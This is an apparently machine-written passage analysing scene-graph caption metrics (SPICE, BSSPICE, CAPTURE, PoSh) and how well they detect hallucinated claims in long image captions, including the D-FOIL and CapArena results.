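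Lin and colleagues define SPICE over triples, as in the harbour calculations above. The original version also counts every object as a unit of its own, so the hallucinated harbour caption has 16 units (eight objects, two attributes and six relations) instead of eight. This changes how much each error costs:

| Harbour caption | F1 over triples | F1 over original SPICE units |
|---|---|---|
| With both errors | 0.53 | 0.62 |
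| Umbrella sentence deleted | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Dog put in the boat, umbrella kept | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Correcting the dog's position raises the score over triples by 0.13 but the original SPICE score by only 0.07, because original SPICE already counted the dog and the boat as matches on their own. Original SPICE is therefore less sensitive to relation errors than the version used with D-FOIL.

It also keeps only one node for each kind of object and stores numbers as attributes, so a wrong number counts as only one error. But this merges the two dogs in the earlier harbour caption into one node, even if the parser makes no mistakes.

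SPICE did well at its original task of ranking captioners. Across the entries in a 2015 captioning contest, its correlation with human judgments of overall quality was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for METEOR, a word-overlap metric. When people rated only correctness, the two metrics were close, at 0.89 for SPICE and 0.86 for METEOR. For single captions, SPICE's rank correlation with human scores was 0.45, while people's scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. This last comparison is the most relevant here because a detector has to judge single captions, but it was made on short captions.

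### SoftSPICE and BSSPICE

Exact matching treats "a man wears a hat" and "a man has a hat on" as different facts if the parser gives them different relations. SoftSPICE, which Li and colleagues introduced along with their parser, replaces matching with a measure of similarity. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each part of a graph into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors shows how similar the parts are, with 1 for identical ones. Each part of the caption's graph takes the score of its closest counterpart in the reference, and the metric averages these scores:

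$$\text{SoftSPICE}(G_c, G_r) = \frac{1}{|V_c|} \sum_{e_c \in V_c} \max_{e_r \in V_r} \cos(e_c, e_r)$$

Here *V*꜀ and *V*ᵣ are the vectors for the parts of the two graphs. The sum runs only over the caption's parts, so the score works like precision and doesn't penalize omissions. The first sentence of the harbour caption would score 1.0 by itself.

BSSPICE, short for Bi-SoftSPICE, adds the other direction. Lin and colleagues also compute the score from the reference to the caption, which works like recall, and take the harmonic mean:

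$$\text{BSSPICE} = \frac{2 \, S_{cr} \, S_{rc}}{S_{cr} + S_{rc}}$$

*S*꜀ᵣ is SoftSPICE from caption to reference and *S*ᵣ꜀ is SoftSPICE from reference to caption.

Soft scores cluster near the top of the scale. In the parser tests, the Stanford parser's graphs scored 17.0 on SPICE and 81.5 on BSSPICE, while the best parser's scored 76.8 and 96.8. The gap between the two parsers is therefore about 60 points on SPICE but only about 15 on BSSPICE. This doesn't matter if the metric is only used to rank captions, but a BSSPICE of 0.9 doesn't mean that a caption is "90% correct".

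### CAPTURE

CAPTURE combines exact and soft matching and scores objects, attributes and relations separately. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption*, designed it for long captions. It has four steps:

1. The FACTUAL parser produces both graphs, with sentence merging.
2. A list of 317 stop words removes abstract nouns such as "foreground". This removed 28% of the object phrases in one set of test captions.
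3. Identical elements and synonyms get a score of 1. Each remaining element gets the cosine similarity of its closest counterpart.
4. These scores give a precision, a recall and an F1 for each of the three kinds of element.

*Patch Matters* writes out the final score, in which objects, attributes and relations have weights of 5, 5 and 2:

$$\text{CAPTURE} = \frac{5\,F_1^{\text{obj}} + 5\,F_1^{\text{attr}} + 2\,F_1^{\text{rel}}}{12}$$

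Relations thus make up a sixth of the score. Suppose a caption and its reference each have eight relations, and one of the caption's relations is wrong. Without soft matching, the relation F1 would fall from 1 to 0.875 and CAPTURE would fall by 0.021. With soft matching, if the wrong relation has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one, CAPTURE falls by only 0.004.

Dong and colleagues chose the weights by checking how well the scores agreed with ratings of captions for the same image. The average rank correlation was 0.602 with the default weights, 0.588 with no weight on relations and 0.595 when relations counted as much as objects and attributes. So changing the weight on relations hardly affected the agreement. Either the raters paid little attention to relations, or CAPTURE matches them too crudely to add much.

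Results from *Patch Matters* (2025) suggest that the matching is at least part of the problem. Across 30 combinations of captioning models and methods, attribute F1 ranged from 31 to 64, but relation F1 only from 47 to 60. After weighting, differences in attributes can change the total score by up to 13.5 points, and differences in relations by only up to 2.2.

CAPTURE's agreement with people also varies from one test to another. On 100 images in the original paper, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.38 for SPICE. In *Painting with Words* (2025), which proposes a competing metric, CAPTURE's correlation was only 0.34. The original paper's larger set of 4,870 images doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because its ratings come from a text-only GPT-4 that compared captions with references. Agreement with those ratings shows that two text comparisons give similar results,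 but it doesn't show that either detects false claims.

### What SC-Captioner changed

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SC-Captioner*, set out to fix three faults in CAPTURE:

- It calculates precision against the reference alone, so it penalizes true objects that the reference leaves out.
- It matches attributes without checking which objects they belong to.
- It compares relations as whole phrases, which they consider too crude for something so varied.

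For the first, they had GPT-4o list more objects and attributes for each image, and people checked the objects. Precision uses this wider set, while recall still uses only the reference.

The change matters most when references are short. Zhang and colleagues tested captioners on two sets of 500 images. References in the first set come from a collection that averages about 14 attributes per caption, while those in the second average about three. Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, had a CAPTURE score of 58.0 on the first set and 46.5 on the second, while its object precision on the revised metric was 83.7 and 81.1. The images differ too, but the captioner seems unlikely to have performed so much worse on the second set. CAPTURE probably fell mainly because the references contained less to match.

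The fault with attributes is easy to see in a caption that gives the man a black coat and puts a yellow dog in the boat. CAPTURE collects "black" and "yellow" from both texts and finds a perfect match. The revised metric first pairs each object *o*ᵢ in the caption with the most similar object *o*ᵢ* in the wider set, and then compares only the attributes of that pair:

$$P_{\text{attr}} = \frac{\sum_i s(o_i, o_i^*) \sum_{k} \max_{l}\, s(a_{ik}, a^*_{il})}{\sum_i s(o_i, o_i^*)\, n_i}$$

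The function *s* gives the similarity of two words, *a*ᵢₖ are the *n*ᵢ attributes of object *o*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢₗ* are those of its counterpart. The swapped colours now get partial instead of full credit. If "black" and "yellow" have a similarity of 0.6, attribute precision is 0.6. An invented object's attributes have little effect on attribute precision, because the object's low similarity to anything in the image also reduces its weight in the denominator. An invented striped umbrella would therefore mainly lower the object score.

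For relations, the revised metric replaces graph matching with questions. GPT-4o writes five questions about each image, people check them, and a language model answers "yes", "no" or "n/a" from the caption alone. The score is the share of correct answers. Without further training, Qwen2-VL got 17.6% on the first test set and LLaVA-1.5 got 9.2%. These low scores suggest that most answers were "n/a" because the captions didn't mention the relation. The score therefore seems to reflect omissions more than false relations, and the metric can't detect a false relation that none of the five questions covers.

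The revised metric agrees better with people overall. In a test reported in the supplement to *SC-Captioner*, four people ranked captions from four models for 100 images. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.46 for the revised metric, 0.38 for CAPTURE and 0.32 for METEOR. People judged precision and recall together, so the result doesn't show how much better the metric detects hallucinations. The metric also needs new lists and questions for every image, so using it on a benchmark that doesn't already have them takes a lot of work.

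### A case with 20 triples

Correcting an error in a caption doesn't always raise its F1 by much, because F1 combines precision and recall. Suppose a caption and its reference have 20 triples each and 12 of them match. F1 is 2 × 12 / (20 + 20), or 0.600. The caption's other eight triples include at least one false triple and several true ones that the reference doesn't mention. The table shows the effect of different edits.

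| Edit to the caption | Matches | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Delete a false triple | 12 of 19 | 0.632 | 24/39 = 0.615 |
| Delete a true triple that the reference omits | 12 of 19 | 0.632 | 24/39 = 0.615 |
| Replace the false triple with a true one that matches | 13 of 20 | 0.650 | 26/40 = 0.650 |
| Replace it with a true one that the reference omits | 12 of 20 | 0.600 | 24/40 = 0.600 |
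| Keep it and add a true triple that matches | 13 of 21 | 0.619 | 26/41 = 0.634 |
| Keep it, add a true triple that matches and another false one | 13 of 22 | 0.591 | 26/42 = 0.619 |

When an annotator deletes an unmatched triple from a caption, F1 rises by the same amount whether the triple was false or true. This matters for D-FOIL, where the corrected captions are mostly shorter. Ranking a corrected caption above the original therefore doesn't show that the metric can distinguish falsehoods from true details.

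Replacing the false triple with a true one raises the score by 0.050 if the reference mentions the new fact and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Unchanged scores seem to be common even for short captions. Li and colleagues estimate that about a third of the pairs in FOIL get tied SPICE scores because matching is exact. If the reference contains neither the original noun nor its replacement, swapping them has no effect.

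The last two rows are the most awkward for hallucination detection. A caption that keeps the fabrication and adds a matching fact scores 0.634, which is more than the 0.615 for the caption corrected by deletion. Even with a second fabrication it scores 0.619. In general, adding a triple that has a probability *p* of matching raises the expected F1 whenever

$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.600, a captioner would on average gain from any additional statement with more than a 30% chance of matching.

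Something like this happens with real captions. Dong and colleagues built a system that adds details to a model's captions and filters out objects that a detector can't find. For one version of LLaVA-1.5, it raised the average CAPTURE score from 51.5 to 57.2. Recall rose from 43.6 to 53.1, but precision fell from 65.6 to 62.5. Some of the unmatched details could be true, so the captions may not have become less accurate. But if they had, the higher score would have hidden the decline.

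Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used CAPTURE as a training reward. The captioner's object recall rose from 62.2 to 64.4, while its precision fell from 80.5 to 79.8, this time measured against the wider set of objects. Their own reward, which penalizes adding wrong content, raised recall to 66.0 with a precision of 80.2. Without the penalty, precision was 77.5.

Reporting precision separately would solve part of the problem. In the table, precision ranks the caption that deletes the fabrication above the two that keep it. But precision also favours very short captions, as the first harbour example showed.

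The score doesn't drop any further if a deletion leaves the text incoherent. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes that CAPTURE doesn't measure whether a caption is well formed. SPICE doesn't either, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes captions are well formed.

### Triples missing from the reference

The starting caption's F1 is 0.600 whether one or all of the eight unmatched triples are false. Only more information about the image can distinguish these cases, and the simplest way to get it is to collect more references. With Li and colleagues' parser, SPICE ranked 76.7% of FOIL pairs correctly with one reference and 86.9% with four.

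However, SPICE combines all references into one graph, so each new reference also adds facts that the caption is expected to include. In the 2015 contest, with 40 references for each image, captions written by people had an average SPICE score of only 0.074. Scores like this can still rank captioners, but they are almost no help in judging how much of a caption is true. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the additional facts only to calculate precision.

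Another option is to have people draw a graph of the image itself. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024) uses such graphs, which tie attributes to their objects and give each relation a direction. Drawing a graph takes far more work than writing a caption, and these graphs have gaps too, as GQA's do.

### One error among many triples

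In the worked case, deleting a single false triple or replacing it with one that matches raises the score by between 0.015 and 0.050. If both texts were twice as long, with 24 matches out of 40, the gain would be about half as large. A reader might still consider the error serious, for instance if the caption invents a person.

A small difference in score is enough to rank two captions, but not to judge a single caption against a threshold, because references also vary. Qwen2-VL's CAPTURE score differed by 11 points between the two test sets described above. A threshold that can detect a single wrong triple in one set is therefore unlikely to do so in the other.

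Scoring the caption by its lowest triple similarity instead of the average, as ALOHa does with objects, can avoid the dilution but causes more false alarms. In the worked case, the lowest-scoring triple could easily be a true detail that the reference leaves out, and a single parser error could determine the whole caption's score.

Scoring each sentence separately makes a false triple affect the score more and helps a reader locate it. A nine-sentence caption with 20 triples has about two per sentence, so one false triple would roughly halve its sentence's precision. But the parser still has to work out what "she" or "it" refers to, and a sentence whose details are all true but missing from the reference would score zero.

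### Different words and similar facts

Exact matching is especially strict with relations because all three parts have to match. If each part independently had an 80% chance of using the same word or a listed synonym, only 51% of relations with the same meaning would match. In the 2015 contest, human captions scored 0.190 on objects and 0.023 on relations, the same relation score as two of the automatic captioners. Those captioners are very unlikely to have described relations as well as people did, so the relation score evidently measured something else, probably how often captions used the same common phrases.

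Li and colleagues reduce this problem in the parser's training data. (player, hold, racket) and (racket, held by, player) describe the same fact, so their annotators use the active form whenever possible. The annotators also choose from about 400 verbs and 100 prepositions. A smaller vocabulary makes matches more likely, but it can remove differences in meaning. If "leaning on" and "standing against" become the same relation, a metric can't detect a caption that uses one in place of the other.

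Soft matching needs no fixed vocabulary. With one reference and the same parser, SoftSPICE ranked 85.7% of FOIL pairs correctly, nine percentage points more than SPICE. But FOIL changes only nouns, and false relations are harder to detect. The phrases "dog left of boat" and "dog right of boat" share almost all their words and would appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be very close.

Suppose a false triple has a similarity of 0.95 to the reference triple "dog in boat", while a true paraphrase such as "puppy sits in rowing boat" has a similarity of 0.80. BSSPICE then gives the false triple more credit than the true one. If the false triple is the only mismatch between a caption and a reference with 20 triples each, BSSPICE falls from 1.000 to 0.9975, while SPICE falls to 0.950.

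A list of opposites could prevent the most obvious mistakes, such as confusing left with right or above with below. It would require little computation, but it wouldn't cover cases like "beside" and "in". A model trained to decide whether one statement contradicts another could handle more of these, but it would require more computation and make its own errors. It would also need information about which dog and which boat each statement refers to.

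Another weakness of soft matching is that several caption triples can take their score from the same reference triple. If the reference contains the triple (dog, in, boat), a caption that describes the dog as both in the boat and beside it gets high scores for both claims. Matching each reference triple only once would prevent this, but it would also penalize captions that split one fact into two harmless triples, such as (dog, in, boat) and (dog, sit in, boat).

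### Parser errors in both graphs

Parsing errors can distort either graph. *Video Description* (2018), a survey, gives the example of "white dog swimming through river", where a parser might record "swimming" as the object and "dog" as its attribute. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) shows a caption that was parsed incorrectly, which could make the caption's SPICE score wrong.

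Parsing errors add up when the two texts use different wording. Suppose two captions state the same 20 facts, and a parser gets 80% of the triples right in each. If its errors are independent and never match each other, about 64% of the facts are parsed correctly in both graphs. F1 is then about 0.64, close to the starting score in the worked case, even though the captions agree completely. In the parser tests, merged sentence graphs matched the experts' triples less than 80% of the time.

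Parser errors can also raise the score when the wording is the same. If both texts call the sky serene and the parser makes the same mistake in each, the two wrong triples match and count towards the score. Parsing sentence by sentence also helps when a metric compares a hallucinated caption with its correction, because the sentences that the annotator left alone produce identical triples in both. A parser that reads the whole caption at once may parse an unedited sentence differently after a change elsewhere. In the worked case, deleting the false triple raises F1 to 0.615, but if the change also makes the parser lose one matching triple, F1 drops to 0.579, which is below the original caption's score.

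A better parser reduces these errors but usually takes longer to run. If people draw the reference graph by hand, only the caption has to be parsed, but the parser's systematic mistakes would then no longer match the same mistakes in the reference graph. Soft matching helps only with some parsers. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on FOIL from 65.7% to 53.6% with CDP-T5, an older parser.

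Long captions can also exceed a parser's length limit. *CoRe* (2026), which still uses CAPTURE, reports that the limit cut off at most 2.1% of its models' captions in one benchmark, or 5.5% for the model that wrote the longest ones. These rates are low, but the metric can't detect errors in the lost text, which is presumably at the end of the caption.

### Errors shared with the reference

If the caption and the reference both mention an umbrella that isn't in the image, the umbrella counts as a match. If one of the 12 matches in the worked case is a shared error like this, deleting it from the caption leaves 11 matches and lowers F1 from 0.600 to 0.564, so the metric penalizes the correction. A perfect parser or a better matching rule wouldn't help, because the two texts do agree.

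Adding references can make this worse. When a metric combines several references into one graph, a false triple counts as correct if even one reference supports it. Requiring at least two references to agree would remove many such errors, but also true details that only one writer noticed. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake.

Model-written references create a related problem with style. Dong and colleagues found that captioners trained on GPT-4V's captions generally had higher CAPTURE scores, and GPT-4V wrote some of the references in their larger test set. On another benchmark with some GPT-4V references, *Patch Matters* reports a score of 62.3 for Mini-Gemini, an open model, but 57.4 for GPT-4o and 51.8 for Claude 3.5. The paper attributes Mini-Gemini's higher score to high-quality GPT-4V captions in its training data. That may be right, but learning to mention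 the same things as GPT-4V, including things that aren't in the image, would also raise the score.

D-FOIL could have the same problem, since its captions and references both come from OpenAI models. Independent human references would help most. They are slow to write for 180-word captions, and people make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less likely to match a captioner's.

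## How graph-based scores performed on corrected caption pairs

Graph-based metrics beat most other metrics on D-FOIL, the 200 pairs of hallucinated captions and human corrections. But always choosing the shorter caption, regardless of content, may beat all of them.

### Scores on the 200 pairs

The table gives each metric's pair accuracy. The three graph-based metrics use the large version of DiscoSG-Refiner as their parser.

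| Metric | Compares the caption with | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | Reference | 91.5% |
| BSSPICE | Reference | 89.0% |
| SPICE | Reference | 86.5% |
| Polos | Image and reference | 75.5% |
| CAPTURE | Reference | 74.0% |
| METEOR | Reference | 61.3% |
| BLEU-4 | Reference | 53.8% |
| CIDEr | Reference | 52.0% |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 50.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | Image and reference | 37.5% |
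| FLEUR | Image | 18.0% |
| Longer caption wins | Nothing | 2.0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that graph-based metrics are better at detecting "subtle semantic issues", such as wrong objects or relations, which metrics based on word overlap or embeddings often miss.

Although GPT-4o is grouped with FLEUR as "VLM-based", it saw only text on this test. It was given the reference caption and the two candidates, and asked which candidate was closer to the reference "in meaning and detail". GPT-4o identified the corrected caption in 183 of the 200 pairs (91.5%) by comparing text, so this result doesn't measure how well it checks a caption against an image.

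FLEUR scores captions using the image but no reference caption. On FOIL's one-word changes, it ranks 96.8% of pairs correctly, and Polos ranks 93.3% correctly with one reference, according to Inoue and colleagues. On D-FOIL, Polos falls to 75.5% and FLEUR to 18.0%. Random ranking would get about 50%, so unless FLEUR often gave both captions in a pair the same score, it must have scored the hallucinated caption higher in most pairs. The hallucinated caption is usually longer, so one possible reason is that FLEUR gives higher scores to more detailed captions.

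### Choosing the shorter caption

In the last row of the table, Lin and colleagues report a baseline that always chooses the longer caption. It is right in only four of the 200 pairs (2.0%). Always choosing the shorter caption could therefore be right in as many as 196 pairs, compared with 183 for GPT-4o and 178 for BSSPICE.

The exact figure depends on how many pairs have equal lengths and how the scoring treats them:

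- If a tie counts as wrong, the shorter-caption rule scores 98% minus the share of tied pairs.
- If a tie earns half a point, it scores exactly 98%.
- If a tie counts as right, it scores at least 98%. Anderson and colleagues used this convention when they tested SPICE on pairs of short captions.

Ties are quite possible, because changing "left" to "right" doesn't change the length. Under the strictest convention, 13 tied pairs would lower the rule's score to GPT-4o's, and 18 would lower it to BSSPICE's.

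Lin and colleagues don't state their scoring convention. If they had marked each of the 200 pairs simply right or wrong, every score would be a multiple of 0.5%, but their BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores correspond to 107.5, 122.5 and 100.5 correct pairs. Giving half a point for ties would explain these scores, as would scoring the 400 captions one by one, and the convention may have differed between metrics. Lin and colleagues say their code and data are available, so anyone who has them can check the convention by counting tokens.

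How ties are counted also affects how to read RefCLIPScore's 37.5%. If the error comes after CLIP's 77-token limit, both captions may get the same score. If ties count as wrong, these ties alone may explain the result. If ties earn half a point, RefCLIPScore must have given the hallucinated caption the higher score more often than the corrected one.

The shorter-caption rule shows that a method can score high on D-FOIL without checking the captions' content. The rule is not a usable detector, because a caption's length doesn't determine whether it is true.

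### Why deletion favours some metrics

Deleting a triple that doesn't match the reference raises F1 in SPICE and BSSPICE, whether the triple is true or false. This matters more with pair accuracy, which counts only which caption scores higher, not by how much. However, neither metric measures length directly, and if they only favoured short captions, they would presumably score closer to 98%.

If 30% of a caption's triples match the reference, deleting one triple at random raises SPICE 70% of the time. If 60% match, deleting one raises SPICE 40% of the time. The proper baseline for SPICE on shortened captions therefore depends on how closely the captions match their references, and isn't a fixed 50%. Lin and colleagues don't report average SPICE scores on D-FOIL, so it isn't clear how far 86.5% is above that baseline.

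Metrics that count words respond differently to the same deletion. If an annotator deletes "He holds an umbrella", the caption loses "he" and "an", which probably occur in the reference. Such matches raise a METEOR score, so the deletion can lower it. Some of the gap between METEOR and BSSPICE may come from these lost matches and have little to do with detecting false claims.

Graph metrics have an advantage in detecting incorrect relations. If the caption puts the dog beside the boat and the reference puts it in the boat, most of the words match but the triple doesn't. SPICE's score drops, while a word-overlap score barely changes. Accuracy on D-FOIL's pairs reflects both this advantage and the effect of deletion, and a single figure can't separate them.

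Deletion may also partly explain CAPTURE's lower score. Lin and colleagues' version of SPICE counts only triples, but CAPTURE also scores objects separately and gives them two and a half times the weight of relations. If the annotator deletes "A dog is beside the boat", and that was the caption's only mention of a real dog, the caption loses a correct object along with the false relation. For example, the original caption and the reference might each have ten objects, seven of them matching, and eight relations, four of them matching. With exact matching and no change in the attributes, the deletion lowers object F1 from 0.700 to 0.632 and raises relation F1 from 0.500 to 0.533. CAPTURE then falls by about 0.023, so it ranks the hallucinated caption higher, while SPICE over triples would rank the corrected one higher.

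### The shared reference

The GPT-4.1 descriptions that guided the corrections also served as references, so copying from them could have raised the scores. BLEU-4 rewards shared runs of up to four words and ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in the same order, but both are close to 50%, which suggests that annotators didn't copy many long phrases. This is weak evidence, because deletions could have cancelled out the benefit of copying, and annotators could have used facts from the descriptions without copying the wording.

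FLEUR is the only metric in the table that compares captions with the image alone. Its low score could have causes other than the lack of references, so it can't show how much the shared references helped the other metrics. An image-based detector that does well on long captions would be a more useful comparison.

### What 200 pairs can distinguish

BSSPICE's 89.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about four percentage points in each direction. Because all metrics scored the same pairs, examining the pairs on which two metrics disagree is more informative than comparing their confidence intervals.

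BSSPICE got 178 pairs right and SPICE got 173. Even if they disagreed on only five pairs, the most favourable case for BSSPICE, a sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap between GPT-4o and BSSPICE is also five pairs, so the same calculation applies. D-FOIL therefore doesn't establish an order among the top three.

BSSPICE leads CAPTURE by 30 pairs, a gap too large to attribute to chance however the disagreements are distributed. The gap could still have an uninteresting cause, such as how each metric responds to deletion.

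The gains from the better parser are mostly very small. Compared with merging sentence graphs, DiscoSG-Refiner-large raises BSSPICE from 88.0% to 89.0%, a gain of two pairs, while the base version lowers it to 87.5%. SPICE scores 86.5% with all three methods. CAPTURE gains nine pairs, from 69.5% to 74.0%, which might be a real improvement, but the overall scores aren't enough to tell. If the parser corrected nine rankings and spoiled none, *p* would be 0.004, but if it corrected 20 and spoiled 11, *p* would be 0.15.

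### A more accurate parser with worse results

The table gives each parser's SPICE score against expert graphs, on the random test set and on the set with the densest graphs, followed by the D-FOIL accuracy of each metric that uses that parser. DiscoSG-T5 is a T5 model fine-tuned to generate the graph for a whole caption at once.

| Parser | Random set | Dense set | SPICE on D-FOIL | BSSPICE on D-FOIL | CAPTURE on D-FOIL |
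|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTUAL-T5, merged | 49.4 | 52.7 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 69.5% |
| DiscoSG-Refiner-base | 64.3 | 67.3 | 86.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| DiscoSG-Refiner-large | 66.2 | 67.3 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 74.0% |
| DiscoSG-T5-base | 52.7 | 38.4 | 42.0% | 49.5% | 43.5% |
| DiscoSG-T5-large | 69.4 | 53.0 | 53.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% |

DiscoSG-T5-large parses the random set better than DiscoSG-Refiner-large, yet SPICE is right in only 53.0% of D-FOIL pairs with it.

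Lin and colleagues link the T5 parsers' poor results on such tasks to their weakness on dense graphs. That can't be the whole explanation, because DiscoSG-T5-large and FACTUAL-T5 with merging score almost the same on the dense set (53.0 and 52.7) but differ by 33.5 points on D-FOIL.

Instability is a more promising explanation. DiscoSG-T5 writes a new graph for each caption, so editing one sentence can also change the triples from other sentences. Merging gives unedited sentences the same triples in both captions, and DiscoSG-Refiner keeps most of the merged graph. In the earlier case with 20 triples, deleting a false one raised F1 by only 0.015. If DiscoSG-T5's accidental changes shift F1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about as much as losing one match lowers it, the corrected caption scores higher only about 62% of the time. With 200 pairs, the confidence interval around 53.0% extends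 to about 60%, so instability could account for most of the drop.

The same parsers also do badly when captions share no sentences, which points to a more general fault. On CapArena, a benchmark of captions from different models, SPICE's rank correlation with people's ranking of the models is 0.363 with merged graphs and 0.033 with DiscoSG-T5-large. One possible fault is that the graphs stop early. A graph of 20 triples takes roughly 200 tokens to write, and the basic example in the parser package from Li and colleagues sets a limit of 200 tokens. If DiscoSG-T5 ran with a similar limit, its graph could miss any error near the end of a caption, and pairs that differ only there would tie.

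The T5 parsers may also have learned to leave out claims that look like hallucinations, because annotators corrected such errors in the training data. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because DiscoSG-Refiner learned from the same data and also deletes triples, but didn't show a similar drop.

Alternatively, a different version of the parser may have produced the D-FOIL scores. In the preprint, Lin and colleagues gave DiscoSG-T5-large a parsing score of 48.6, not 69.4, and didn't test it on D-FOIL. The published paper doesn't specify which training run they used for D-FOIL. They could narrow down the explanation by reporting how many triples each parser produces, how many caption pairs receive tied scores, and how often triples from unedited sentences change.

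Parsing accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a parser is for scoring captions. Lin and colleagues tested other variants of DiscoSG-Refiner-large on DetailCaps, Dong and colleagues' larger set of rated captions. The variants' parsing scores ranged from 48.9 to 66.7, but SPICE's rank correlation with the ratings ranged only from 0.417 to 0.423. When two captions differ in one place, parsing both the same way probably matters more than matching an expert's graph.

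### Agreement with human preferences

The same metrics are much worse at predicting which of two captions people prefer. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human judgments on pairs of detailed captions, mostly written by 14 VLMs. Annotators considered how precise and informative each caption was, penalized hallucinations strictly, and could call a tie.

The table compares these results with D-FOIL and DetailCaps. The third column shows the share of CapArena judgments that a metric reproduces. The last two columns show Kendall rank correlations, the first with people's ranking of the 14 models on CapArena and the second with GPT-4o's caption ratings on DetailCaps.

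| Metric | D-FOIL pairs | CapArena judgments | CapArena ranking | DetailCaps ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer caption wins | 2.0% | 58.5% | 0.582 | 0.088 |
| METEOR | 61.3% | 61.2% | 0.560 | 0.277 |
| CAPTURE | 74.0% | 58.2% | 0.582 | 0.408 |
| BSSPICE | 89.0% | 55.4% | 0.538 | 0.403 |
| SPICE | 86.5% | 53.5% | 0.407 | 0.422 |
| Polos | 75.5% | 47.9% | 0.363 | 0.348 |
| FLEUR | 18.0% | 45.8% | 0.297 | −0.035 |

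The 58.5% for length comes from Cheng and colleagues' preprint. Lin and colleagues report 68.3%, which would make length the best predictor in their table, but they probably copied that number from the wrong row of the preprint. The preprint gives 68.3% for agreement between annotators, one row above length, and Lin and colleagues' other two figures for length match the preprint's.

Caption length predicts only 58.5% of people's choices, but that is still slightly more than any of the three graph metrics. CAPTURE and length also rank the models equally well. The 14 models form 91 pairs, and a correlation of 0.582 means that 72 of those pairs are in the right order. For each graph metric, switching from merged graphs to DiscoSG-Refiner-large corrects the order of a net total of only two pairs.

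The percentages for CapArena and D-FOIL aren't directly comparable. CapArena judgments have three possible outcomes, so chance is below 50%. If a tenth of the judgments were ties, a metric that randomly guessed a tie a tenth of the time, and otherwise picked each caption equally often, would agree with them 41.5% of the time. The CapArena figures may not be fully comparable with each other either. Those for Polos and FLEUR match the preprint, but Cheng and colleagues report 52.5% for CAPTURE, while Lin and colleagues report 57.6% even with merged graphs. The two groups may have handled ties differently.

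Weak agreement with annotators on CapArena does not prove that graph metrics miss hallucinations, because an annotator may prefer an informative caption with one small error to a vague caption with none, and captions by different models vary in many ways at once. But the comparison does show that BSSPICE's 89% on D-FOIL does not indicate how well it judges long captions in general. The longer caption tends to win on CapArena but almost always loses on D-FOIL, so a metric's response to length can help it on one benchmark and hurt it on the other. METEOR scores about 61% on both, which puts it far behind BSSPICE on D-FOIL but ahead of it on CapArena.

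GPT-4o's two results aren't directly comparable either. Its 62.7% on CapArena matches the preprint's figure for a judge that was given the image and a human-written reference, while the judge that scored 91.5% on D-FOIL wasn't given the image.

On DetailCaps, the graph metrics correlate with the ratings at about 0.4, compared with 0.088 for length. This is the best evidence in these results that the metrics measure more than length. However, the ratings are also text comparisons, so the correlations aren't evidence that the metrics detect false claims.

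### A test that would separate the explanations

A new test would need pairs in which truth, length and similarity to the reference don't all change together. Annotators could make several edits to each hallucinated caption, and the metrics could score the captions against independent references. The table shows how often the edited caption should score higher than the original under two explanations of the D-FOIL results.

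| Edit to the hallucinated caption | If the metric detects false claims | If it only penalizes unmatched triples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the false claim | Usually | Usually |
| Delete a true claim that the reference omits | Half the time or less | Usually |
| Replace the false claim with a true one in the reference, at equal length | Usually | Usually |
| Replace it with a true one that the reference omits, at equal length | Usually | Mostly ties |

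The second and fourth edits are the informative ones, but D-FOIL doesn't report separate results for either. For SPICE, the last column follows from the formula, so the test would mainly show how often such cases arise with independent references. BSSPICE is harder to predict because soft matching gives partial credit to every triple. It might penalize a false claim more than a true one that the reference omits, or less if the false claim closely resembles something in the reference.

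Results should also be reported separately for objects, attributes, numbers and relations, and for errors that affect one sentence or several. D-FOIL includes both false objects and false relations, so a metric could reach 89% while missing most of the relation errors if these are a small share of the pairs. VisionHall would be a good starting point because Wada and colleagues have already labelled its errors by type and each sample has a reference caption, but the test would still need all four edits for each caption.

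If two metrics disagree on 10% of pairs and one is five percentage points better, about 310 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Confirming a one-point gain, like the one the better parser gave BSSPICE, would take about 3,900 pairs if the metrics disagreed on 5% of them. These numbers apply to each error type separately, so a reliable result for relation errors alone would need more relation pairs than the total number of pairs in D-FOIL.

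## Using a scene graph as a list of claims to verify

SPICE and CAPTURE can count a fact as correct only if it appears in a similar form in both graphs. The PoSh metric of Ananthram and colleagues instead uses a graph to list the claims in one description, then uses a language model to judge whether the text of the other description states each claim.

Researchers had already used generated questions to compare a summary with its source. For image generators, Chen and colleagues describe Davidsonian Scene Graph, which breaks a prompt into a graph of small propositions and asks a model whether the generated image shows them. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) sets out the steps of Woodpecker, an early method for captions. A language model lists the main objects in a caption and writes questions about their presence, number and attributes. An object detector and a VLM answer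 from the image, and another model rewrites the caption to fit the answers. None of the questions cover relations, so if a caption says a cat is holding a white hat when the cat is wearing it, Woodpecker confirms the cat, the hat and the colour but leaves the error in place.

### From graph to questions

PoSh compares a caption with a reference caption in four steps:

1. It parses both texts, using coreference to join the sentence graphs. Each element keeps a link to the words it came from.
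2. For each object, it looks for a phrase that identifies the same object in the other text. It tries the plain name and then fuller descriptions, such as "tall man" or "man on horse". It keeps the simplest one that the language model, Qwen3-14B, can find there.
3. It asks about the attributes and relations of the objects it has found. The model answers each question with a number from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit). Its instructions allow paraphrases but not inferences.
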